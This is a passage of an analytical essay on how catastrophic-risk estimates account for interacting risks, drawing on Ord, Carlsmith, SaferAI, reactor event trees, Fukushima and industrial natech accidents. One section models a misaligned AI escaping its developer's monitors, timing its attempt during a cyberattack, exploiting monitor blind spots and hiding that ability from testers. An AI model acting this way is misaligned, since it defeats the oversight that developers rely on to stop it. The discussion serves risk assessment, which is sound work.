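The rows add up to about 19%, while Ord's total is one in six, or 16.7%. Independence and rounding are enough to explain the gap. If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. The plain sum is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five. Ord's total would also fit mild positive dependence between the risks, and the figures are too rough to tell the two apart. Ord says that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which for AI alone means anything from 3% to 30%.

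In an appendix to the book on how risks combine, Ord notes, like Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, that the overlap between risks hardly matters when all of them are close to zero. The effect is small in his own table. If the rows are independent, removing the 10% risk from AI would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, or by 9.1 points instead of 10. The other 0.9 points cover cases in which something else would have destroyed humanity's potential anyway. This overlap would exist even if AI had no effect on pandemics or war.

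*The Precipice* does deal with interactions elsewhere, under the name of risk factors. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* defines such a factor as something that affects several other existential risks. Ord guessed that if we knew the great powers would not go to war with each other, about a tenth of all existential risk over the century would disappear. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war. He put the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, but guessed in an interview that its contribution as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

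These 1.7 points have no row of their own because, in Ord's account, great-power war adds to risk mostly by making other catastrophes more likely. If Ord considered war when he estimated the rows for AI, pandemics and the other risks, those rows already include the points, and adding them to the total would count them twice. The nuclear row doesn't include them. Ord says it leaves out how being on the brink of nuclear war could raise other risks even if no war occurs.

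*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* for measuring each hazard's contribution as if the hazards were nearly independent. This is true of the table but not of the whole book, which also includes a guess about great-power war, one of the few published numbers for an effect that runs across several risks. The guess is still far from an interaction contrast, because Ord estimated how total risk would change without war but not how much of the change would come through AI. Learning that there will be no great-power war would also be good news about international relations in general, so some of the tenth might reflect that news rather than the effect of preventing a war.

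The scope of the table's AI estimate is also unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five things that "unaligned AI" could cover: systems that don't try to do what their operators want, systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes, systems that serve a malicious operator, systems that follow humanity's stated values but not its true ones, and systems that cause harm indirectly, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy. Ord concentrates on AI seizing control but mentions other threats, so the 10% could cover all five or only some. If that estimate leaves out malicious operators, the table may have no row for some of the worst forms of misuse.

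In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord returned to four of the risks several years later. He concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen. He also argued that language models could increase the risk of bioterrorism by making it easier to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. A pandemic started with the help of AI would presumably belong in the row for engineered pandemics, though a reader estimating the total risk from AI would want to include it under AI too. Either choice is reasonable as long as the event appears only once in the overall total.

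### When a total is larger than the sum of its causes

In two surveys, the estimate of total risk is higher than the sum of the estimates for the listed causes, which might look like evidence that risks are worse in combination. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates for eight causes, as Aird records them, were 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4% for wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars, 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, and less than 0.1% each for a natural pandemic and nuclear terrorism. These add up to about 17.6%, which is below 19% even though the sum probably counts nuclear wars twice.

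The other survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimates for the period to 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for human extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. Catastrophe here meant roughly 800 million deaths or more, which is far worse than in the Delphi study. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of their 1% total.

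Interactions between risks can't explain these gaps, because the total probability can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however strongly the risks interact. The lists may be incomplete, and people may have kept some probability for unnamed causes. Another possible explanation is that the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give a 1% chance of extinction, one entirely from AI, one entirely from pandemics and one entirely from nuclear war. The median for each cause is zero, but the median total is 1%. Testing whether forecasters allowed for dependence would require comparing each person's total with that person's estimates for the separate causes.

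The tournament also found a strong positive correlation between participants' estimates for AI risk and their estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This might reflect temperament, or a shared view of how fragile civilisation is. It doesn't show that an AI disaster would make a pandemic more likely.

Averaging forecasts can create a positive dependence between risks that every forecaster considers independent. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe and a catastrophic pandemic a 10% chance each, another gives them 1% each, and both consider the two risks independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally should put each risk at 5.5%, and the chance of both at the average of 1% and 0.01%, or about 0.5%. Multiplying 5.5% by itself gives only 0.3%. The averaged figure is higher because one disaster would be evidence that the more pessimistic forecaster was right, which would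 raise the probability of the other.

The tournament's totals are too uncertain to reveal an interaction of a few percentage points. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. The effect was probably weaker for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but no one had tested it on them.

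### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took a different approach in 2021. For each of the six conditions in his model of power-seeking AI, he estimated the probability by 2070 assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI agents that can plan strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
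| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Each of the six numbers is a conditional probability, so multiplying them doesn't assume independence. If harmful power-seeking tends to occur in worlds that are also bad at stopping it, the 40% for the fifth condition should already reflect that. This makes the dependence between the steps explicit, so a critic can dispute it one step at a time.

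People may not condition each probability properly on the earlier conditions having been met. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is already in crisis by the time these systems exist. In a crisis, the fourth condition has a probability of 80% and the fifth 60%. In calmer times, they have probabilities of 50% and 20%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying those averages gives a 26% chance that both conditions hold, but the correct figure is the average of 48% and 10%, or 29%. The overall risk would then be 5.7% instead of 5.1%. To get this right, a forecaster has to realise that society is more likely to be in crisis if harmful power-seeking has occurred, and raise the fifth probability from 40% to about 45%.

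The error grows when the combined estimates come from people who disagree about every condition. Suppose an optimist gives each of six conditions a 50% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives totals of 1.6% and 53%, which average 27%. Averaging their answers first gives 70% for each condition, and a total of only 12%. The same problem affects simulations that draw a value for each condition at random from a range of opinions. Unless the draws are linked, most simulated people will be optimistic about some conditions and pessimistic about others, whereas real researchers tend to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

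In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned Carlsmith's argument into a software model, in which a user can change an estimate and see how the result changes. This makes disagreements easier to locate, because someone who doubts the total can check whether a different view of the third condition would be enough to change it. But the model still relies on Carlsmith's chain, which covers one route, in which AI systems take power for themselves, and has no separate variables for war, misuse or damaged institutions. If these make takeover more likely, their effect is included somewhere in the fourth and fifth probabilities.

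To add Bales's argument to the chain, one would estimate the chance of a wider crisis, and then estimate the probability of each of the last three conditions twice, with and without the crisis. That would add four numbers to Carlsmith's six. The arithmetic is easy, but every new estimate would depend on judgement about a situation that has never occurred.

### Networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

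Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to build more ambitious models. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI. The models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Each quantity has a probability distribution for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. SaferAI divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts supplied some of the estimates, and language models playing the part of experts supplied others. Both worked from AI systems' scores on hacking tests.

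This kind of model can show an interaction between the effects of AI. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If AI only doubled the number of attempts, the total would be $20 million. If it only tripled the success rate, the total would be $30 million. With both changes, the total would be $60 million, so the interaction contrast is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10, or $20 million.

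As with the Federation of American Scientists' formula, the contrast comes from the multiplication rather than from a discovery about AI. It is more credible here because the number of successful attacks equals the number of attempts times the share that succeed, and both factors are measurable in principle. But they may not change independently. If AI mainly brings in unskilled attackers, the number of attempts may rise while the average success rate falls.

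The nine models are separate, so they leave out the interaction that matters most to Bales. Responding to attacks on hospitals and on power companies may require the same emergency teams, and each attack would do more damage while the other was under way. A network could represent this with a variable for defenders' capacity and an arrow from it to each attack's chance of success. Modellers would then have to estimate how quickly that capacity runs out.

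### Whether an overall estimate is enough

A forecaster who has given only a total could argue that it already accounts for interactions between risks. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has presumably considered that wars, pandemics and weak governments might contribute. If so, the 10% includes every interaction they could think of, and raising it to allow for interactions would count them twice. The surveys support this argument to some extent. When people gave a total that was higher than the sum of the listed causes, they may have been allowing for dangers the list left out, which a detailed model can't do.

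The defence is right about the arithmetic but less convincing as a description of what forecasters do, because readers cannot check whether forecasters considered the interactions or pictured each risk in an otherwise normal world. Overall judgements are also unstable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who put the loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, said of his numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Looking for an interaction worth one or two percentage points in such a figure would be hopeless.

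Readers also can't update the total when circumstances change. Ord argues that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, but his original table doesn't show how much this should change the risk from AI. His guess about great-power war is more helpful, since it implies a total risk of 15% if there is no such war. If the chance of war was 20%, the total risk given a war would have to be 23.3% for the average to be 16.7%. If the chance of war then doubled to 40%, the overall risk would rise to 18.3%. A reader who disputed any of these numbers could replace it and recalculate the total.

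Readers can also use conditional estimates, even rough ones, to catch mistakes. According to Aird, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at about 5%, but at about 70% if AI abilities jumped suddenly. These figures are consistent only if the chance of a sudden jump is at most about 7%, since 7% of 70% is already about 5%. Shah later raised the overall figure to about 9% because he had become more pessimistic about such jumps. If the 70% figure still held, the chance of a jump could then be at most about 13%. Aird cautions that Shah may not have meant his remarks literally.

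Two forecasters can also agree that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% and disagree about what to do. One might believe that the risk is the same whether or not there is a war, while the other believes that it is 5% without a war and 30% with one, and that the chance of war is 20%. Preventing war would halve the risk in the second forecaster's view but leave it unchanged in the first's. A government choosing between diplomacy and AI safety research needs to know which forecaster is right.

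An overall estimate is therefore most useful as a check on a more detailed one. The conditional figures, weighted by how likely each condition is, should add up to the overall estimate. If they don't, the forecaster has to change one or the other. The table shows where interactions between risks enter each set of estimates, and one further figure that would reveal more of them.

| Estimate | Where interactions appear | A figure that would reveal more |
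|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Absent from the joint figures. The shared weakness of developers and regulators appears only in words | One panel's estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe |
| Ord's table | Open for great-power war and climate change as risk factors, otherwise buried in the rows and total | The share of the effect of great-power war that comes through AI |
| 2008 conference survey | Buried in the total, if present | Each participant's total beside the same person's separate causes |
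| Forecasting Research Institute | Buried in the totals, if present | The chance of an AI catastrophe given a nuclear war |
| Carlsmith's chain and its 2023 software version | Open between the six conditions, buried for war, misuse and weak institutions | The last three probabilities with and without a wider crisis |
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Open within each attack, absent between attacks | The success rate of one attack while defenders are busy with another |

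## Fukushima and the event trees used in reactor safety

Many of these estimates lack a figure for how likely one safeguard is to fail once something else has gone wrong. Nuclear engineers have estimated such figures since the 1970s, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major accident. His Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each.

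### How event trees and fault trees work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study, explains how to draw an event tree in an appendix, *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975). The tree starts with an initiating event, in this case a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. The analyst then lists, in roughly chronological order, what the plant has to do to prevent a release of radioactivity. The plant must stop the nuclear reaction, cool the core, remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, remove heat from the building, and keep the building sealed. Each of these five steps can succeed or fail, so the path splits in two at each one, producing 32 possible sequences.

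The analyst calculates how often a sequence happens by multiplying the frequency of the pipe break by the probability of the outcome at each split, given everything that has already happened on that path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling and containment each fail 1% of the time when considered alone. If the two were independent, a pipe break followed by both failures would happen once in 10 million years. But in the NRC's example, the core melts if emergency cooling fails at the start, and the containment is then sure to fail too. The probability at the last split is therefore 100%, and the accident happens once in 100,000 years. The NRC points out that drawing a tree doesn't imply that the failures in it are independent. By working through dependencies like this one, it cut one version of the tree from 32 sequences to 12.

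The probability at each split usually comes from a fault tree, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains. The analyst starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if the tank that supplies them is empty. If each pump fails independently 1% of the time and the tank is empty 0.1% of the time, cooling fails about 0.11% of the time, mostly because of the tank.

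Fault trees also help analysts find parts that several systems share. In one type of reactor, three safety systems drew their water from the same tank. Anyone who assessed the systems one at a time would count the tank in each, but might not notice that losing it would disable all three at once.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The tank is a possible source of common-cause failure, but electric power is a more important one because most of a plant's safety systems stop without it. The NRC therefore gave power its own place in the event tree. This is the best way to handle a shared cause the analyst knows about. But two pumps might also fail together because of a design mistake, poor maintenance or dirty water, and nobody can list every such cause.

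The beta-factor model covers the unlisted causes with one number. Beta is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every part in the group. If each of two parts fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose two parts each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause then disables both parts 0.1% of the time. Each part also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, so both fail separately at the same time 0.0081% of the time. In total, both parts are down about 0.108% of the time, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

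Adding more parts then does little good. A third part lowers the chance that all of them fail from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas it would lower the chance a hundredfold if failures were independent. With only two parts, halving beta to 5% lowers the chance to 0.059%. An operator may therefore do better to make the second pump different from the first than to buy a third.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first nuclear guidance on modelling such failures to the 1975 study, and list several more guidelines from 1989 to 2007. The models became more detailed as data accumulated. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, says that other models have largely replaced the beta factor, because the beta factor ignores cases in which two parts out of three fail together. The NRC itself uses alpha factors, which analysts can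 calculate by counting failures. If 100 failures in groups of three pumps disabled one pump 95 times, two pumps 3 times and all three twice, the alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where data are scarce, so it is the obvious model to try for AI.

Even with decades of data, the NRC usually models common causes only among similar parts of the same system in the same reactor. It accepts that leaving out links between systems can make the risk look too low, but including them would create groups too large for the data to support. One such link appeared in 1998 at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where failures of the seal packing affected both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, even though using two kinds of pump is supposed to make joint failure less likely.

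### The Fukushima accident

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude-9 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan and cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami disabled most of them. Operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three of the six reactors melted down. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this the worst accident at a nuclear plant since Chernobyl in 1986.

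An event tree can easily represent this sequence, with one split for outside power and another for the generators, but the probability at the second split is hard to estimate. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its two backup generators fail together 0.108% of the time, as in the example above. It would then lose all power about once in 18,500 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an earthquake cuts outside power and also causes a tsunami that floods both generators. The plant would then lose all power about once in 950 years, or nearly 20 times as often. The beta factor doesn't help here, because analysts estimate it from records of ordinary breakdowns, which include few tsunamis.

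The mistake at Fukushima was therefore less in the logic of event trees than in what people had put into them. According to the IAEA's final report, quoted in International Business Times, the plant had weaknesses "not fully evaluated by a probabilistic safety assessment", although IAEA standards recommended one. Between 2007 and 2009, a new method predicted a magnitude-8.3 earthquake off Fukushima that could lead to a tsunami hitting the plant, but the plant's operator, TEPCO, did not act on the warning. In World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, IAEA head Yukiya Amano blames a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable".

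Low estimates of risk can encourage this kind of complacency. The NRC acknowledges that limited data made the 1975 study's calculations uncertain, and that the study's executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with unwarranted assurance. Critics attacked the figures, and the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission later disavowed the summary, and the method might have died out if the major accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had not revived interest in it.

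### Assessing several reactors together

Coman and Poghosyan (2018), in *IAEA Project*, note that most nuclear sites have more than one operating reactor. Before Fukushima, however, analysts mainly assessed one reactor at a time. They sometimes allowed for shared equipment but paid little attention to accidents at several reactors at once.

At Fukushima, trouble at one reactor made it harder to save the others. Crews needed the same equipment in several places, and high radiation and hydrogen explosions interrupted their work outdoors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) concludes from the accident that reactors and fuel stores on the same site can affect one another, and that the timing of simultaneous accidents can strain the equipment and emergency resources they share. Bales expects AI harms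 to be worse together through the same mechanism, in which one emergency uses up the capacity to respond to the next.

Even accurate assessments of each reactor don't show how often two or three would fail together, so analysts have to estimate this for the site as a whole. To do that, they need to know which events can affect the whole site, what the reactors share, and how an accident at one would interfere with work on the others.

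The IAEA ran its first project on these assessments from 2012 to 2015 and published a full method in *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023). In a presentation on the accident, the IAEA recommends considering natural hazards together, whether they strike at the same time or one after another. The same advice would apply to chemical plants, where earthquakes and storms can also start accidents.

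Better data can lower estimates of dependence. When the NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, it found that only about 10% involved similar parts in different reactors. It concluded that some of its models overstated this kind of dependence, and now recommends multiplying the relevant factors by 0.1 until it has better estimates. This is compatible with what happened at Fukushima, because generators at neighbouring reactors can flood together even if they rarely break down for the same reason. The 10% figure comes from equipment failures, and the NRC covers earthquakes and floods in a separate volume.

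### A small event tree for AI

The same method can show how an attack that uses AI might make a misaligned system harder to stop. Here the initiating event is a misaligned system trying to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. An automated monitor may detect the attempt and block it. If the monitor misses it, the developer's security team may notice and shut the system down. But sometimes criminals are also using AI to attack the developer's network, which interferes with the monitor and keeps the security team busy. The probabilities below are made up.

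| | No attack | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the attempt | 10% | 30% |
| Security team then fails to stop it | 20% | 60% |
| Attempt succeeds | 2% | 18% |

The attack triples the chance of failure at each split, so it makes the attempt nine times as likely to succeed, raising the chance from 2% to 18%. When there is no attempt, the attack adds nothing to the risk of escape. The interaction contrast for escape between the attempt and the attack is therefore 18 − 2 − 0 + 0, or 16 percentage points.

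Suppose attacks are under way 10% of the time and attempts happen at random times. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds is then 3.6%. An analyst who left the attack out of the tree and multiplied the average failure rates, 12% for the monitor and 24% for the team, would get 2.9%. Multiplying averages understated the risk in Carlsmith's chain for the same reason.

The attack has its own place in this tree, as electric power does in the NRC's. A beta factor could cover shared causes that nobody has identified, such as a blind spot common to two monitors built on the same language model, but beta matters less when the barriers are unreliable. If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts, and 10% of those misses have a shared cause, 1.81% of attempts get past both. This is less than twice the 1% expected if the monitors failed independently, compared with eleven times for the reactor parts.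 Beta would have to be much higher to make a large difference. If half the misses had a shared cause, 5.25% of attempts would get past both monitors.

Developers could measure this by giving both monitors the same test cases and counting how often they miss the same ones. This would estimate beta for the kinds of attempt in the test, though not necessarily for the kinds a real system would make.

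### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the reactor method into a workbook for assessing an AI system. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each one they write scenarios, working forward from the system with event trees or backward from the harm with fault trees. They then estimate the probability of each step given the previous ones. For example, they might multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Test results can inform these estimates. If testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, an assessor could use that as partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

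The main change is that assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. They pick one of nine likelihood levels, based on orders of magnitude, and one of six severity levels. The workbook converts each pair into a single risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands to avoid false precision about events with no track record. This is reasonable, but the bands also hide moderate interactions. The 2.9% and 3.6% in the example above would fall in the same band, so assessors would report the same likelihood whether or not they made the mistake.

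The workbook handles dependence well within a scenario, because each step is conditional on the ones before it. Assessors can also fill in an optional matrix that pairs each feature of the system with every other, to find interactions between them. If they find an important one, such as between cybersecurity knowledge and access to a sensitive network, they add a new scenario with its own likelihood and severity. There are too many combinations of three or more features to check them all, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend drawing on known and imagined threats.

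Dependence between scenarios is harder to handle, and the workbook mostly avoids it by reporting the highest risk level in each category instead of a sum. This avoids counting overlapping scenarios twice and doesn't require assuming independence, but it doesn't measure total risk. Suppose an assessor finds 100 equally severe scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance of happening. The highest individual probability is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one happens is 9.5% if they are independent. A developer could remove half of these scenarios without changing the reported level.

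Wisakanto and colleagues leave correlated failures across several AI systems to future work, though they regard this as a crucial gap and suggest Bayesian networks as one way to model overlapping scenarios. For now, their workbook has a similar limitation to reactor assessments before Fukushima, which looked mainly at one reactor at a time. An assessor could add the criminals' attack to a scenario about a misaligned system, but only if they thought of it themselves. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was still in early user testing and they had not yet published full case studies.

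Other work on AI accident sequences maps the steps without assigning probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a separate flowchart from hazard to harm for each of six risks, including cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and geopolitical conflict. To model combinations, someone would have to find where a step on one chart changes the probability of a step on another, as the cyberattack does in the tree above, and then estimate by how much.

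### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Reactor analysts have failure records for pumps, valves and generators, and the NRC has analysed more than 900 near misses and other warning events going back to 1969. Nothing comparable exists for AI safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can't easily divide a modern AI system into components and measure how often each one fails. Developers also retrain and replace their systems, so a failure rate from last year's model may not apply to this year's, whereas a pump of a given design changes little in a year.

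The other problem, which more data would not solve, is that an AI system may act strategically. Unlike a pump, which can't choose when to fail, a misaligned system might wait for an attack on its developer before trying to escape. In the example above, its chance of success would then be 18%, compared with 3.6% if attempts happened at random times, even though every probability in the table would still be correct.

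A strategic system could also choose its method. Suppose a monitor catches 98 out of 100 kinds of escape attempt every time and always misses the other two. It would miss 2% of attempts if the system picked methods at random, but a system that had found the two blind spots would get past it every time. For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard calculations of failure rates are not enough for a system that can discover and exploit new ways to fail. They compare modelling advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

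Analysts could deal with part of this by adding another split near the start of the tree, for whether the system can choose when to act. If there were a 20% chance that it could, and it would then always wait for an attack, the overall chance of success would be 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 3.6%, or about 6.5%. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the 20% would have to come from tests of whether the system can recognise an attack and wait for one, and a system able to do that might also be able to hide that ability from the testers.

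## Industrial accidents triggered by earthquakes and storms

An earthquake can start a fire at a refinery and also cut off the water needed to put it out. Engineers call this kind of accident a natech, short for "natural hazard triggering a technological disaster". Fukushima was one, and others have happened at refineries and chemical plants. A large cyberattack or a war could likewise start an AI accident and disable the safeguards against it.

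### The Kocaeli earthquake of 1999

A magnitude-7.4 earthquake struck northwest Turkey at 3:02 a.m. on August 17, 1999, killing about 17,500 people. *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake* (Girgin, 2011) reconstructs what happened at two industrial plants, partly from interviews with managers who were there.

At the Izmit oil refinery, three fires broke out at about the same time. Workers put out the smallest, in a chemical warehouse, within half an hour. The second began when a 115-metre chimney collapsed and broke 63 pipes. The third began in four tanks of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, when their floating metal roofs bounced against the walls and made sparks. The earthquake had also cut the electricity and wrecked the pumps and pipes that brought water from a lake. The crews had about 36,000 cubic metres of water in reserve, but much of it had slopped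 out of uncovered tanks, and the diesel pumps were much weaker than the electric ones.

After seven hours, crews had put out the fires in two of the burning tanks and had the other two under control. Then a joint at the bottom of one tank gave way, fuel poured out, and the fire spread. It also reignited the fire at the broken pipes, which crews had put out that morning. Fuel was still flowing to the pipes, and the valves that could have stopped it were too close to the burning tanks to reach. After 16 hours, the crews retreated. Putting out the fire took five days and help from several countries, and the evacuation around the refinery stopped people from searching the rubble for survivors.

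Across the bay, the earthquake damaged three tanks at an acrylic fibre plant and released about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and highly flammable. The concrete basins meant to catch spills cracked. The system for suppressing vapour needed water pressure, but the water pipes had broken. The emergency generator survived the earthquake, but workers could not run it because it stood near the tanks and might have ignited the vapour. Hospitals were full of earthquake casualties and could not properly treat people poisoned by the chemical.

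Industrial sites across the region had the same problems. Girgin cites a survey of 19 of them, all of which lost electricity, lost water or water pressure, and were short of staff. The two plants had emergency plans and were known for complying with safety rules, but their plans assumed an accident on an otherwise normal day.

A 1976 study for the refinery estimated that a magnitude-7.5 earthquake would occur nearby once in 125 years. Because the new tanks would last about 50 years, it set the largest earthquake to expect at 6.5 to 7.0. The 1999 earthquake alone can't show that the 125-year figure was wrong, although Girgin says it showed that these estimates were inaccurate. The study's clearer mistake was to set the largest expected earthquake below 7.5, because the 125-year figure implies a one-in-three chance of a magnitude-7.5 earthquake during the life of the tanks, if earthquakes arrive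 at random.

The refinery later planned for four fires at once, and for a fire in one of the largest tanks with little water to fight it. But plants also compete for the same firefighters and hospitals. *Natech, a Critical Component in Turkiye's Disaster Management*, which also covers the 2023 earthquakes, finds that Turkey still plans for industrial accidents triggered by earthquakes plant by plant, with no regional or national plans.

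### The Arkema fires of 2017

The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which can catch fire by themselves unless they stay cold. In August 2017, rain from Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the water rose above the level the equipment was designed for, and the plant lost its main power, backup power and refrigeration. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but the flood eventually cut the power to those too, according to ICIS (2018), a chemical industry news service. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxides burned in three fires, according to the CSB's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*. Inspectioneering (2018) reports that 21 people sought medical attention and more than 200 residents had to leave their homes for a week.

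Deep enough water could stop all three of the plant's seemingly separate layers of protection: the power grid, the backup generators and the trailers. They were therefore open to the same kind of common-cause failure as the generators at Fukushima.

Good Morning America reports that Arkema called the flooding "unprecedented". The CSB report, quoted in The Texas Tribune (2018), says that long-serving employees could not remember a flood deeper than two feet, so the company did not consider flooding of its safety systems a credible risk. Memory is a poor guide to rare events, because a flood that happens once a century on average has a 67% chance of not happening in any given 40 years.

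### Fragility curves and the natech calculation

Since 2012, EU law has required the most hazardous industrial sites to cover natech risk in their safety reports, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC. To estimate the expected loss per year, analysts multiply three quantities at each intensity of the hazard and add up the results:

expected loss = sum over intensities of (frequency × probability of damage × loss given damage)

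The middle quantity comes from a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a structure suffers a certain level of damage at each intensity, such as each strength of shaking. Salimbeni, De Angelis and Ciucci (2022), in *Earthquake NaTech Risk Assessment in Major-Hazard Industrial Plants, a Case Study*, say that the most common form is lognormal, which one can write as:

P(damage at intensity x) = Φ(ln(x / m) / β)

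Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the intensity at which damage has a 50% chance, and β sets how gradually the probability rises with intensity. Suppose a tank has an m of 0.5 g, or half the acceleration of gravity, and a β of 0.5. The chance of damage is then 8% at 0.25 g, 50% at 0.5 g and 92% at 1 g. If shaking of those three strengths comes once in 50, 200 and 1,000 years, an earthquake damages the tank about once in 200 years. The strongest shaking accounts for less than a fifth of the damage events because it is rare.

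Analysts can fit a fragility curve to past damage, calculate it from a model of the structure, or ask experts to estimate it. Storage tanks have unusually good damage records. *Fragility Analysis of Atmospheric Storage Tanks by Observational and Analytical Data* (Bezir, Öztürk and colleagues, 2021) compiles data on 4,509 tanks from 31 ground motions. About 29% of the tanks had at least moderate damage, and about 3% were in the worst category, which includes collapse. But Salimbeni and colleagues warn that such records mix different kinds of damage and rely on subjective judgements of severity, and that some types of equipment have no published curves.

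Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani (2021), in *Assessment of risk modification due to safety barrier performance degradation*, work through the calculation for an invented site with 13 tanks and pressure vessels. A flood two metres deep comes once in 500 years. It has a 41.1% chance of destroying a particular petrol tank, and the spilled petrol then has a 90% chance of igniting. Multiplying the flood's frequency by these two probabilities gives a fire about once in 1,350 years.

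Whether the fire spreads depends on safeguards that the same flood can disable. *The Role of Safety Barrier Performance Depletion* (2022), a shorter account by the same researchers, puts the chance that the foam system fails to start at 0.5% normally and 100% during the flood. For the system that sprays water on pressure vessels, the chance rises from 4.3% to 100%. Fireproofing, which needs no power, is less affected. Its effectiveness falls from 99.9% to 85%, though the size of this drop comes from a survey of experts.

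Accounting for the fire's spread hardly changes the average number of deaths per year, because the worst outcomes are rare. But it greatly increases an index that squares the number of deaths and so gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Compared with the first fire alone, the index is about 1.5 times as high if the safeguards keep their normal reliability, and more than six times as high if the flood damages them.

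The example still leaves out some dependence. Misuri and colleagues keep the chance that outside firefighters fail at 10% during the flood, which looks optimistic given what happened in the Kocaeli earthquake. They also treat what happens to each neighbouring tank as independent once the first is on fire. Their figures imply a 0.7% chance that the two nearest ordinary tanks both burn at full strength. But each tank burns at full strength only if the firefighters fail, and the same crews would probably serve both. If the crews either reached both tanks or reached neither, the chance would be ten times as high, at 6.8%.

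### A map of how natural hazards interact

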